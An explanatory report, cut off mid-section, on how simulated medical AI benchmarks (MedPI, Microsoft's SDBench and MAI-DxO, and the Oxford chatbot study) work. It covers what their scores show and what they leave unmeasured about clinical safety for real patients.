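# Simulated medical benchmark scores and clinical safety: what the scores show and what patient use requires

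## What simulated benchmarks measure and what clinical safety means

A medical AI benchmark is a fixed set of clinical tasks with a method of scoring the answers. Researchers run the same set on several AI systems, and sometimes on physicians, to compare them. Most of these systems are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can hold a conversation. Some newer benchmarks involve no patients or human examiners. One language model plays the patient, the model under test plays the doctor, and another model marks the conversation. Developers often cite a high score as early evidence that a system is ready for clinical use. The strength of that evidence depends on what the test measured and on what "safe" means in medicine, where the word has a more exact meaning than in ordinary speech.

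### The parts of a simulated test

The simplest test material is the vignette, a written summary of a patient's case that is usually complete and tidy. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 vignettes. Physicians rated each answer without knowing its source, using a rubric (a list of marking criteria) that scored 11 domains, including accuracy and safety, from 1 to 5.

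A vignette presents all the facts at once. To test whether a trainee can get the facts from a patient, medical schools hire patient actors (also called standardized patients), who are trained to play a patient in a test consultation. A simulated patient is a language model that plays this role from a case description. An automated grader, or LLM judge, is a language model that grades in place of an examiner.

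*MEDPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026) describes MedPI, a benchmark with all of these parts. Software first generates an artificial health record with diagnoses, drugs and laboratory values. A language model playing the patient receives the record as memories, along with an emotional state, and selects at each turn what to reveal or withhold. The model under test, given a plain instruction to act as a doctor, opens a conversation of at most 50 messages. Models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family then write a short panel-style discussion of the transcript and score each relevant item of a 105-item rubric from 1 to 4. The study tested nine models in 7,097 conversations with 366 simulated patients.

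OpenAI's GPT-5, among the best performers, scored between 60% and 70% on core medical competence and on patient safety and care. Those percentages are rescaled marks, not the share of patients who would have received safe care. If a mark of 1 becomes 0% and a 4 becomes 100%, then 65% is an average mark of just under 3. A few disastrous conversations would barely lower the score. If one conversation in a hundred fell from a 3 to a 1, the score would drop by less than a percentage point.

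### What "safe" means for a medical device

The vocabulary of safety comes from a different tradition, the engineering of medical devices. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the international standard for managing the risks of such devices, software included, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health (or to property or the environment). A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one in which people are exposed to a hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Tartal, in *Risk Basics For Medical Devices*, a set of training slides from the US Food and Drug Administration, splits the probability in two:

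P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2 the probability that it leads to harm.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 41-year-old woman who tells a symptom checker that she has had a headache since yesterday. She does not mention that the pain peaked within seconds, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain, and the system does not ask. It suggests a tension headache or migraine and recommends routine follow-up. The hazard is a system that gives reassuring advice without asking how quickly the pain came on. The hazardous situation arises when a woman who is bleeding around the brain receives that advice, and the harm is the death or disability that earlier treatment might have prevented. P1 depends on how often such patients use the system and how often it misjudges them. P2 depends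 on whether they follow the advice and what happens if they do.

A benchmark can estimate one input to P1, the rate of wrong advice on the test cases. P1 also depends on how many such patients will use the system and how many would go to hospital anyway, and those numbers have to come from other sources.

The standard also defines intended use as the use the manufacturer specifies, which typically covers the medical condition, patients, users and setting. It requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify an acceptable level. Clinical safety therefore means an acceptably low risk of harm to patients when a system is used for a stated purpose, by stated users, in a stated setting. A language model can't be called safe in general, because the same model might be acceptable for drafting letters that a nurse checks but unacceptable for choosing a patient's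 disposition, the course of action from self-care to calling an ambulance.

### From exam questions to mock health records

The first widely used medical tests of language models were multiple-choice questions like those in licensing exams, largely because these were convenient. Deborah Raji, who studies AI evaluation at the University of California, Berkeley, told Science News in *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* that medical exams are the most available medical tests and are easy to compile, download and run. Models now get near-perfect marks on them, so the exams no longer distinguish good systems from better ones.

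Researchers turned to written cases with open-ended answers. Goh and colleagues ran two trials of this kind, one with six diagnostic cases in 2024 and one with five treatment cases in 2025. McDuff and colleagues (2025) used 302 published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Researchers then began using patient actors. Tu and colleagues (2025) had physicians and a Google system consult with actors by text chat, following the format of the Objective Structured Clinical Examination, in which trainees are watched and scored during staged consultations. Saab and colleagues (2026) added skin images, heart tracings and documents, and Liévin and colleagues (2026) added repeat visits.

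Simulated patients had meanwhile been developed for teaching. In *Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education*, Li and Lebai Lutfi (2026) note that they are a cheaper and more scalable alternative to actors. Benchmark designers adopted the idea. The most recent tests require the model to take actions as well as give answers. MedAgentBench sets 300 tasks, such as ordering tests or drugs, inside a mock health record system with 100 patient profiles. PhysicianBench has 100 longer tasks, which take an average of 27 software actions each. Ferber and colleagues (2026) tested a system on 574 past emergency cases in a simulated record system. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026) argue that grading only the final answer is not enough for such systems, and that benchmarks should also assess the safety of the process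 and the use of resources.

The older formats are still in use. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics, came out in 2025, and Microsoft's diagnostic test uses simulated cases based on published ones.

### How AI and physicians compare

The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in Nature Medicine, collects eight comparisons of AI with physicians. Seven appear above, and the eighth is a set of six experiments by Brodeur and colleagues (2026).

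| Study | What stood in for the patient | Measure | Physicians | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh 2024 | 6 written cases | Diagnostic reasoning score | 74% | 92% |
| Goh 2025 | 5 written cases | Management reasoning score | 35.7% | 43.7% |
| McDuff 2025 | 302 published cases | Correct diagnosis among top ten | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Tu 2025 | Patient actors | Correct first diagnosis | 66% | 78% |
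| Saab 2026 | Patient actors | Correct diagnosis among top three | 68% | 80% |
| Liévin 2026 | Patient actors | Appropriate plan at first visit | 72% | 95% |
| Ferber 2026 | Simulated record system | Diagnostic accuracy | 78.1% | 87.8% |
| Brodeur 2026 | 76 real emergency cases (one experiment of six) | Exact or near diagnosis | 55.3% | 67.1% |

The AI did better in every row, which is strong evidence of diagnostic and treatment knowledge. But three of the eight studies used written cases, three used patient actors and one used a simulated record system. Ferber's cases came from the records of real emergency patients, but software generated the patient's side of the conversation from discharge summaries. Only the last row tested the AI on real emergency cases without a simulated patient or record system, and even there the model worked from text. The gap in that row was about nine patients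 out of 76, compared with 55 percentage points (89% against 34%) in the same group's experiment on management reasoning. Sivanathan and colleagues add that clinicians had written the notes the model read, and that the model did not include "cannot-miss" diagnoses significantly more often than the physicians did. According to the supplement, findings like these do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care.

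Eight prominent studies are not a fair sample of the field. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to help sort 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Simulated scenarios made up 1,857 of them and exam-style tasks 1,704, together 77%. Another 1,048 used real patient data, and 19 of those were prospective randomized trials, about one in 240 of all the studies. AI beat humans in only 33% of 1,046 head-to-head comparisons, and the result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how well trained the humans were. Many of the studies tested models that are now old, so the 33% probably understates how well current systems perform, but the models' age does less to explain the shortage of trials.

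### Why developers simulate

There are good reasons to test with simulated patients. Fajardo and colleagues point out that patient actors are expensive and take up a lot of expert time, so tests with actors are practical only as occasional audits. A developer who changes a prompt wants to know within a day whether the change made things worse. With a simulated patient, the developer can rerun the same case or change one detail of it.

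The other reason to use simulation is safety. *AIPatient Arena* (2026), a benchmark built on real health records, uses simulated consultations "for safety and scalability". If a system misses a brain hemorrhage in a simulation, no patient is harmed. Because the tester knows the true diagnosis, simulation can also expose failures that would take years to collect in a clinic. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. As the testers cut the patient's history from complete to one-fifth complete, the share of cases that a model identified as ones it could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

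Benchmark designers tend to claim no more than this. *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests models on explaining discharge instructions to simulated patients, proposes its benchmark as a screening step before tests with real patients. Sivanathan and colleagues call a strong simulator score "a screening hurdle a system must clear, not a warrant for deployment", at least until someone has shown that the simulator matches real patients and predicts their outcomes.

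### From a good score to a safe system

The stronger claim, that a system which scores well is safe for patients, needs an argument. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. The simulated patients behave like the real patients who will use the system.
2. The score counts the harms that matter.
3. The grader is right.
4. The result holds outside the test, on other cases and in other places.

All four premises have to hold. Someone who is 90% confident of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 66% confident that all four are true. If any premise is false, the score is poor evidence that the system is safe, though this does not show that the system is dangerous. The following sections explain how to read a headline result, then test the premises in this order.

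The inference is already publicly disputed. In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and two coauthors published an article in the medical journal JAMA on whether autonomous AI will give the best medical care. MATR's *AI Has Human Doctors Asking* (2026) describes their answer as "an emphatic YES". John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, objected that some of the studies the article cited were only simulations, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026). Emanuel replied that the article is a prediction of where things will stand in four years. This is a fair defense of the forecast, but a hospital deciding whether to start using a particular system this year needs evidence about that system.

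Even if all four premises hold, safety still depends on what patients, clinicians and health services do with the output. Three of the eight comparisons above also tested physicians who could use the AI. In the first Goh trial, GPT-4 alone scored 18 points above unaided physicians, but physicians using it gained only 2. In the second, GPT-4 alone led by 8 points and physicians using it gained 7.3. In McDuff's study, physicians using the AI gained about half of its lead. The benefit that reaches the patient can therefore range from almost none of the AI's measured advantage to nearly all of it.

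Clinicians also decide whether to act on harmful advice. Sivanathan and colleagues discuss a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which a decision-support system made harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. Clinicians adopted them fully or in part in 59% of those cases, or roughly one in 22 of all encounters, although follow-up found no patient harmed as a result. When patients consult a chatbot directly, no clinician reviews its answers, which can affect whether and how urgently they seek care, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out.

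*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes task assumptions from outcome assumptions. Researchers can check task assumptions by comparing test conversations with real ones, and better benchmarks can correct them. Outcome assumptions concern what people do after the conversation and what happens to them. Checking these requires studies of real behavior and outcomes, because benchmarks contain no data on either. In the paper's reanalysis of the Oxford trial, in which members of the public used chatbots for medical advice, outcome assumptions accounted for about half of the gap between benchmark performance and performance in use. This share is approximate and comes from one trial, but it suggests that even a much better benchmark would have left much of the gap.

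## How to read a headline result, with Microsoft's diagnostic test as the example

Before asking whether a score supports a claim of safety, a reader needs to know which cases the test used, which version of the system was tested, what counted as a correct answer and which humans it was compared with. Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is a useful example because the company has reported two rounds of results and described the first in detail. The test is the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench). In 2025, Microsoft reported that the system got 85.5% of very hard cases right, compared with 20% for physicians. In October 2026, in the journal Science, it reported 83% for the system and 36% for physicians. The physicians' score rose mainly because the second test let some of them look things up.

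### How SDBench works

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* from 304 consecutive cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025. The journal selects these cases because they are difficult and instructive. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to low blood sugar in a newborn caused by a rare tumor.

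The test-taker, whether a physician or an AI, starts with two or three sentences about the patient. One case opens with a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina who has a fever, low blood oxygen, cloudy patches on lung images and an unusually high share of red cells in the blood. The test-taker can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a single final diagnosis. This format improves on a vignette. Dominic King, who heads Microsoft's AI health unit, explained why in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026): "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

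A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file, including the final diagnosis, and answers the requests. Physicians wrote rules that limit each answer to what a clinician could learn from the question asked or the test ordered. The gatekeeper withholds a scan result until the test-taker orders that scan, and it politely refuses vague requests such as "blood work".

In pilot runs, many requests were for tests that the published article never mentioned. The gatekeeper at first returned "Not Available", which hinted that the test was probably not relevant to the diagnosis. The designers then had it invent a realistic result that fits the rest of the case, without marking the result as invented. This removes the hint, but some of the evidence in a case may no longer come from a real patient. The gatekeeper also has access to the true diagnosis when it generates the result. Real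 test results sometimes mislead, and if invented ones do so less often, the simulated cases are easier than real ones.

A second language model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and marks it from 1 to 5. A 5 means the same diagnosis or a more specific version of it. A 4 means the right disease with a detail missing or slightly wrong, which would leave the patient's care largely the same. A 3 means the right general category but with an error that would change the tests or the outlook, and a 1 means a completely wrong diagnosis that would likely lead to harmful care. Marks of 4 and 5 count as correct.

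The 85.5% from 2025 means that in about 260 of 304 published cases, a language model judged the system's final answer close enough to the published diagnosis to leave the patient's care largely unchanged. The other 44 or so cases could be near misses or dangerous errors, since scores of 3 and 1 both count as wrong.

### How Microsoft checked the gatekeeper and the judge

Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies for clues to the diagnosis, results that nobody had ordered and similar faults. They flagged eight, or 1.6%, and after discussion decided that none had leaked the diagnosis. But the physicians who later took the test made about 14 requests per case. If each request got its own reply and faults were independent, roughly one case in five would contain a reply like those flagged. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether an invented result matched what the patient's own test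 would have shown, because they had no real result to compare it with.

For the judge, Microsoft's in-house physicians marked 56 diagnoses from the most accurate version of MAI-DxO and 56 from human test-takers. Nori and colleagues report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

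A kappa of 0 means two graders agree no more often than they would by chance, and a kappa of 1 means they always agree. If two graders each pass 85% of answers at random, they will agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, of them. If two real graders with the same pass rate agree on 92%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.69.

Kappa between the judge and the physicians grading the same answers was 0.70 for the AI's diagnoses and 0.87 for the physicians' diagnoses. The lower figure makes agreement look weaker than it was because most of the AI's answers were right, so chance agreement was high and a few disagreements were enough to lower kappa. Across both sets, the judge and the grading physicians disagreed on five of 112 diagnoses, and in four of those five the physicians thought the judge was too strict.

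A grading error rate of 4.5% can't explain a 60-point gap between AI and physicians, but it could matter when comparing two versions of the system that differ by three or four points. The sample is also small. The judge was o3, the same OpenAI model that powered the best version of MAI-DxO, which is a reason to use outside graders as well.

### Which version got which score

MAI-DxO is software that has an existing language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, one selects tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to poor-value tests, and one checks the panel's output for mistakes. The panel then agrees whether to ask a question, order tests, or give a diagnosis.

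In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 settled on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong, at a total cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons a patient could find in a hospital, asked about hand sanitizer and confirmed the answer with a laboratory test, at a total cost of $795.

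These costs are estimates. Each visit costs $300, and test prices come mostly from one large US health system's 2023 price list. The main 2025 results were:

| Test-taker | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
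| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), gave the 85.5% figure and also said that MAI-DxO was more accurate and cheaper than physicians. Both statements are true, but of different versions of the system. The version that scored 85.5% cost about 2.4 times as much per case as the physicians did, while the version that cost less than the physicians scored 79.9%. A hospital that expects 85.5% accuracy at a lower cost than physicians is combining the results of two versions.

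The table also suggests that most of the lead over physicians came from the underlying model. o3 alone scored 58.7 points higher than the physicians, and the best version of MAI-DxO added 6.9. The orchestrator helped weaker models more, with an average gain of 11 points across those tested, and its clearest benefit to o3 was lower cost. 凤凰网 reports the same pattern in the 2026 study, where much of the gain came from better underlying models and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the strongest results. A score like this therefore applies only to the model and software version tested, and it no longer describes the product if the vendor changes either.

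Cost claims need the same care. *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is More Than Twice as Good* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes the 2026 announcement as saying that MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis at "half or even one third of the cost". 凤凰网 takes this to mean half or a third of what physicians spent. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* describes a cost-optimized version that scored 81% at less than half the cost of "comparison systems". A buyer would need to ask Microsoft which comparison it meant. The figures are estimates for simulated cases, not savings that any hospital has made so far.

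### Who the physicians were and what they could use

The 2025 study recruited 21 physicians from the US and the UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They typed their requests into a chat window, spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case and produced 764 diagnoses. The best physician got 41% right. They had no time limit but were told to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged haste.

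The physicians worked only on the newest 56 cases, which the developers had set aside. The AI scores in the table cover all 304. This difference doesn't explain the AI's lead, since the AI systems tended to do better on the 56 cases than on the full set.

The ban on outside help matters more. The physicians could not use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. Nori and colleagues sensibly imposed this rule because the original cases are online, and a physician could have found the answer by searching. King and Nori acknowledge that the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or AI, and say that the aim was a fair comparison with "raw human performance". That is legitimate to measure, but few patients depend on a doctor who can't look anything up or ask anyone.

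The 2026 study tested physicians with and without textbooks and online references. It also used a second set of more typical cases from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of emergency department records.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | o3 | GPT-5 |
| MAI-DxO, journal cases | 85.5% | 83.2% |
| Physicians without references | 19.9% | about 22% |
| Physicians with references | not tested | 36.1% |
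| MAI-DxO, emergency cases | not tested | 80.3% |
| Physicians, emergency cases | not tested | 46.8% |

The AI's reported lead over physicians on the journal cases fell from 65.6 percentage points to 47.1. About 14 of the 18.5 points lost came from giving physicians references. Another two came from a slightly higher score for physicians without references, and the remaining 2.3 from a lower score for the AI. The AI's score fell by seven cases out of 304, too few to show that the system got worse.

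Letting physicians use the internet removes one unfairness, but it could also let them find the published case, which the 2025 ban was meant to prevent. If any did, 36% is too high an estimate of what references add. Even so, it is probably the better guide to ordinary practice, and the AI's score is still far higher.

One study can therefore produce several headlines. The AI was 3.8 times as accurate as physicians without references, 2.3 times as accurate as those with them, and 1.7 times as accurate on emergency cases. The subheading of 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives 3.7 times for both rare diseases and emergencies, although the article's own emergency figures give 1.7. Ratios also look most dramatic when the humans score low. The difference in percentage points, or in patients per hundred, is harder to misread.

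### Which humans to compare with

All the physicians in the 2025 comparison were generalists, and the 2026 comparison also left out specialists. In practice, a generalist would refer many of these patients. Nori and colleagues give the example of a hard-to-identify cancer, where the primary care doctor forms a first idea and refers the patient to an oncologist, who orders the advanced tests. They call it unrealistic to expect one doctor to master the full range of cases, and they ask whether an AI should be compared with an individual physician or a whole hospital team. According to Yildirim, the researchers said in 2026 that they "would expect the performance gap to narrow" against specialists.

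The right comparison depends on what care patients would get without the system. At a remote clinic without access to specialists, a generalist with reference books is a fair comparison, and the 2026 result is encouraging. At a teaching hospital, patients would otherwise see a team of specialists, and SDBench has no score for such a team.

*AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) rejects the contest and argues that the goal should be technology that makes good doctors better. If that is the intended use, the useful comparison is between physicians who have the system and physicians who don't. Microsoft's 2025 study had no group of physicians working with MAI-DxO. The system's own score can't replace that comparison, because the share of the AI's lead that physicians gained by using it varied widely in the trials by Goh and McDuff.

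### What the design cannot measure

The largest gap in the test is that, as Nori and colleagues state, none of the 304 journal cases involves a healthy patient or a harmless condition, so they could not measure false positives. A system that always suspected something rare could do well on these cases. In a clinic, the false positive rate could matter more than the accuracy score. Suppose that ten of 1,000 people with a common symptom have a serious disease, and the system finds eight of them. If it also wrongly diagnoses serious disease in 5% of the other 990, it will produce about 50 false alarms, and only about one alarm in seven will be real. The 5% is made up for illustration, and the journal cases can't be used to measure the actual rate.

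The emergency cases are closer to everyday medicine, but they may not fill this gap. The Express Tribune and Yildirim both describe them as emergency admissions. If that means patients who were kept in hospital, the set leaves out the people most at risk of over-diagnosis, those whom doctors examined and sent home.

SDBench also counts the price of tests but not the harm they can do. Price discourages whoever is being evaluated from ordering every test, and it partly reflects how invasive a test is. But a biopsy can cause bleeding, a scan can expose a patient to radiation, and a slow test can delay urgent treatment, so two plans with the same total price can carry very different risks. The 2025 paper lists invasiveness, discomfort and waiting times among the factors a practical system would have to consider.

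The test also involves no conversation with a patient. The gatekeeper, which its designers describe as an "oracle", answers in clinical language from a complete file, whereas a simulated patient may forget, misunderstand or hold back. In the hand sanitizer case, the gatekeeper answered one direct question truthfully, but a real patient in treatment for alcohol withdrawal might well have denied drinking sanitizer.

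Finally, each case ends with the diagnosis, so SDBench, like other benchmarks, has no data on patient outcomes. A correct diagnosis usually helps the patient, but how much depends on whether it comes in time and whether there is an effective treatment.

### What Microsoft claims and what it plans next

Microsoft describes its medical AI in ambitious terms. It put "medical superintelligence" in the title of its 2025 announcement and said that AI's clinical reasoning exceeds that of any individual physician in many respects. According to 박, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the 2026 results an important step towards medical superintelligence.

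However, Microsoft has not claimed that the system is ready for patients. King and Nori say that it is not approved for clinical use, that it needs further testing on everyday conditions and that safe deployment requires evidence from real clinical settings. According to Yildirim, Suleyman said again in 2026 that any real-world use would first need clinical testing. The overstatement tends to come from other people's reports of the result. The headline on Yildirim's article says that the AI is more than twice as good at diagnosing diseases as doctors, and only the text explains that the cases were hard, the doctors were generalists and the costs were simulated.

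Microsoft has also said it will give researchers the benchmark's evaluation code and cost estimator, according to 박. This should let outside groups check the scoring and test other systems in the same way.

The next step is a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to EconoTimes, patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. Reports from October 2026 differ on timing: 박 says the study has begun, Yildirim says testing will start within a couple of months, and EconoTimes says Microsoft gave no start date.

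The study will be a substantial advance because it will test the system with real patients for the first time, but it will test a different skill. The Express Tribune reports that the researchers will examine triage in emergency waiting rooms, which means deciding who needs care first. A system can be excellent at diagnosing a rare disease after a dozen tests and still be poor at identifying, from a few minutes' conversation, which of 30 people can't wait. The 83% result is little evidence of that ability, and agreement with physicians' assessments will not by itself show that patients fare better.

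### Questions to ask of any headline score

1. What exactly counted as a correct answer, and who or what decided?
2. Where did the cases come from, and which kinds of patient are missing?
3. How did the test-taker get its information, and was any of it invented?
4. Which version of the system got this score, and is it the version on offer?
5. Do the accuracy and cost figures come from the same version?
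6. Who were the human competitors, what could they use, and did they face the same cases?
7. How large is the difference in patients per hundred, as well as in "times better"?
8. Is the task in the test the task that the system will do in the clinic?

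## Checking simulated patients against real people

Inferring that a system is safe from its high score assumes that simulated patients behave like the people who will use the system. The simulated patients in many newer benchmarks are meant to do so, though SDBench's gatekeeper is not. In the most direct check, University of Oxford researchers gave the same medical scenarios to about 1,300 people and to simulated users, and had both groups consult the same chatbots. The simulated users scored higher than the people, and their scores poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard.

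### How designers build a simulated patient

Designers usually build a simulated patient from a case record. *DischargeBench* takes its patients' diagnoses, drugs, allergies and family history from real hospital notes. *AIPatient Arena* converts the records of 437 hospital patients into a network of facts. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of chat assistants with varied simulated users, gives the simulated patient an opening message and a private list of about 27 facts from each medical case. Only the graders see the scoring material, which normally includes the diagnosis. The patient may not fill gaps in the record. For example, if a case doesn't mention allergies, the patient may not claim to have none.

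The designers then add a persona, which changes how the patient talks but usually not the medical facts. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) has six personas: cooperative, anxious, terse, confused, skeptical and stoic. Each has a low, medium or high level of seven traits, such as patience and health literacy, and a description of each level is added to the instructions for the model playing the patient. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), which trains medical AI in simulated consultations, a patient with low health literacy might mention "the little white heart pill" instead of atenolol 50 mg. *DischargeBench* also gives each patient poor, partial or accurate recall of their own medical history.

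Finally, rules limit what the simulated patient may say. The Oxford team told its simulated users to stay in character, use lay language, keep messages fairly short and invent no symptoms. Some designs add a supervisor. In *DischargeBench*, a second model checks every message from the patient, corrects small lapses by adding to the patient's instructions, and regenerates any message that badly breaks character.

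### Why simulated patients are easier to talk to

A person with stomach pain has to notice the symptoms, guess which ones matter and find words for them. A simulated patient starts from a record in which a clinician has already done most of this. By default, the language model writes fluent, organized prose and includes every detail unless instructed otherwise. The rule against inventing symptoms keeps the case consistent, but it also removes the mistakes and contradictions found in a real patient's account.

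Some designs make the simulated patient even easier to deal with. *PatientAgentBench* tells its patients not to repeat themselves and lets them assume that the assistant already has their medical history. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, the simulated patient complained of "a bulging disc impinging on a lumbar spinal nerve". The researchers chose this wording for diagnostic clarity and acknowledge that real patients speak more colloquially.

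*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) reports that the most common problems with simulated patients are oversharing and too little variety in behavior. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), experts made similar complaints about a simulated client for training volunteers in emotional support, calling it overly agreeable, shallow and grammatically polished compared with people.

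The largest comparison comes from outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who worked through 165 tasks with AI agents. The simulators were too cooperative and too alike in style, and they rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents therefore succeeded more often with simulated users than with people. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at imitating people, so developers can't count on newer models to solve the problem.

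### How the Oxford study worked

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults online between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems that arise at home, revising each until they agreed on the best of five dispositions: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case, and their combined list became the answer key.

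One scenario describes a 20-year-old student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Like the others, it includes irrelevant details of daily life and medical history, so the reader has to decide which ones matter.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants handled up to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a disposition and named the conditions behind their choice. The conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

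### Where the correct answers were lost

The researchers first gave the full scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. The researchers then measured the results when people talked to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
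| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The first loss, of about 26 percentage points on average, happened during the conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any more symptoms. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

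The models also made mistakes. Two participants with the headache scenario described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o's advice to the first was to lie down in a dark room, and its advice to the second was to seek emergency care. The researchers present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but only the second participant said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a warning sign. The first participant still needed urgent care, and a good reply would have included a question about how the headache began.

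The second loss, of at least 34 points, came between the conversation and the participant's answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the right ones from what they had read. Some of the drop occurred because their shorter lists gave them fewer chances of a match.

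The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have. No chatbot group differed significantly from the control group on dispositions. About 43% of all disposition answers were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

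The models' ranking also changed from step to step. Llama 3 was best at naming conditions without a user, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, and GPT-4o's users named the highest number of relevant conditions per answer. Some of these differences are within the margin of error, but a buyer who chose the model that scored best without users would have had little reason to expect the best result with them.

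### What exam questions and simulated users predicted

Bean and colleagues then asked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They selected 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions. The models usually reached the 60% pass mark. Their exam scores were higher than participants' disposition scores in 26 of 30 pairings of model and scenario, and higher than participants' condition scores in all 30. In several pairings, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results. A few exam scores are noisy because only six questions covered tinnitus and ten covered bleeding around the brain, but better measurement would not eliminate gaps of 60 points.

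To compare real users with simulated ones, the researchers replaced each participant with GPT-4o. They gave it the scenario, the same two questions and instructions modeled on those of CRAFT-MD, an earlier benchmark with simulated patients. They ran ten conversations per scenario with each of the three chatbots, 300 in total.

The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right disposition in 57.3%. The models alone scored 94.9% on conditions, so the simulation reproduced a little over half of the drop from that score to the participants' result. It reproduced none of the drop in correct dispositions, because the models alone also scored almost exactly 57.3%.

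The simulated users were also far too alike. In 26 of the 30 pairings, all ten chose the right disposition or all ten chose a wrong one. If each of ten people had a 43% chance of being right, the probability of such a unanimous result would be about 0.4%. The reported margin of error on the 57.3% is ±5.6 points, calculated as if the 300 conversations were independent. Because the ten results in each pairing were so similar, the sample is closer to 30 results for predicting how the simulated users would do on new scenarios, and the margin is about ±18 points.

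A simulator with the wrong average could still be useful if it showed which scenarios are hard. To test this, the researchers fitted a straight line for each chatbot across the ten scenarios:

human accuracy = a + b × simulated accuracy

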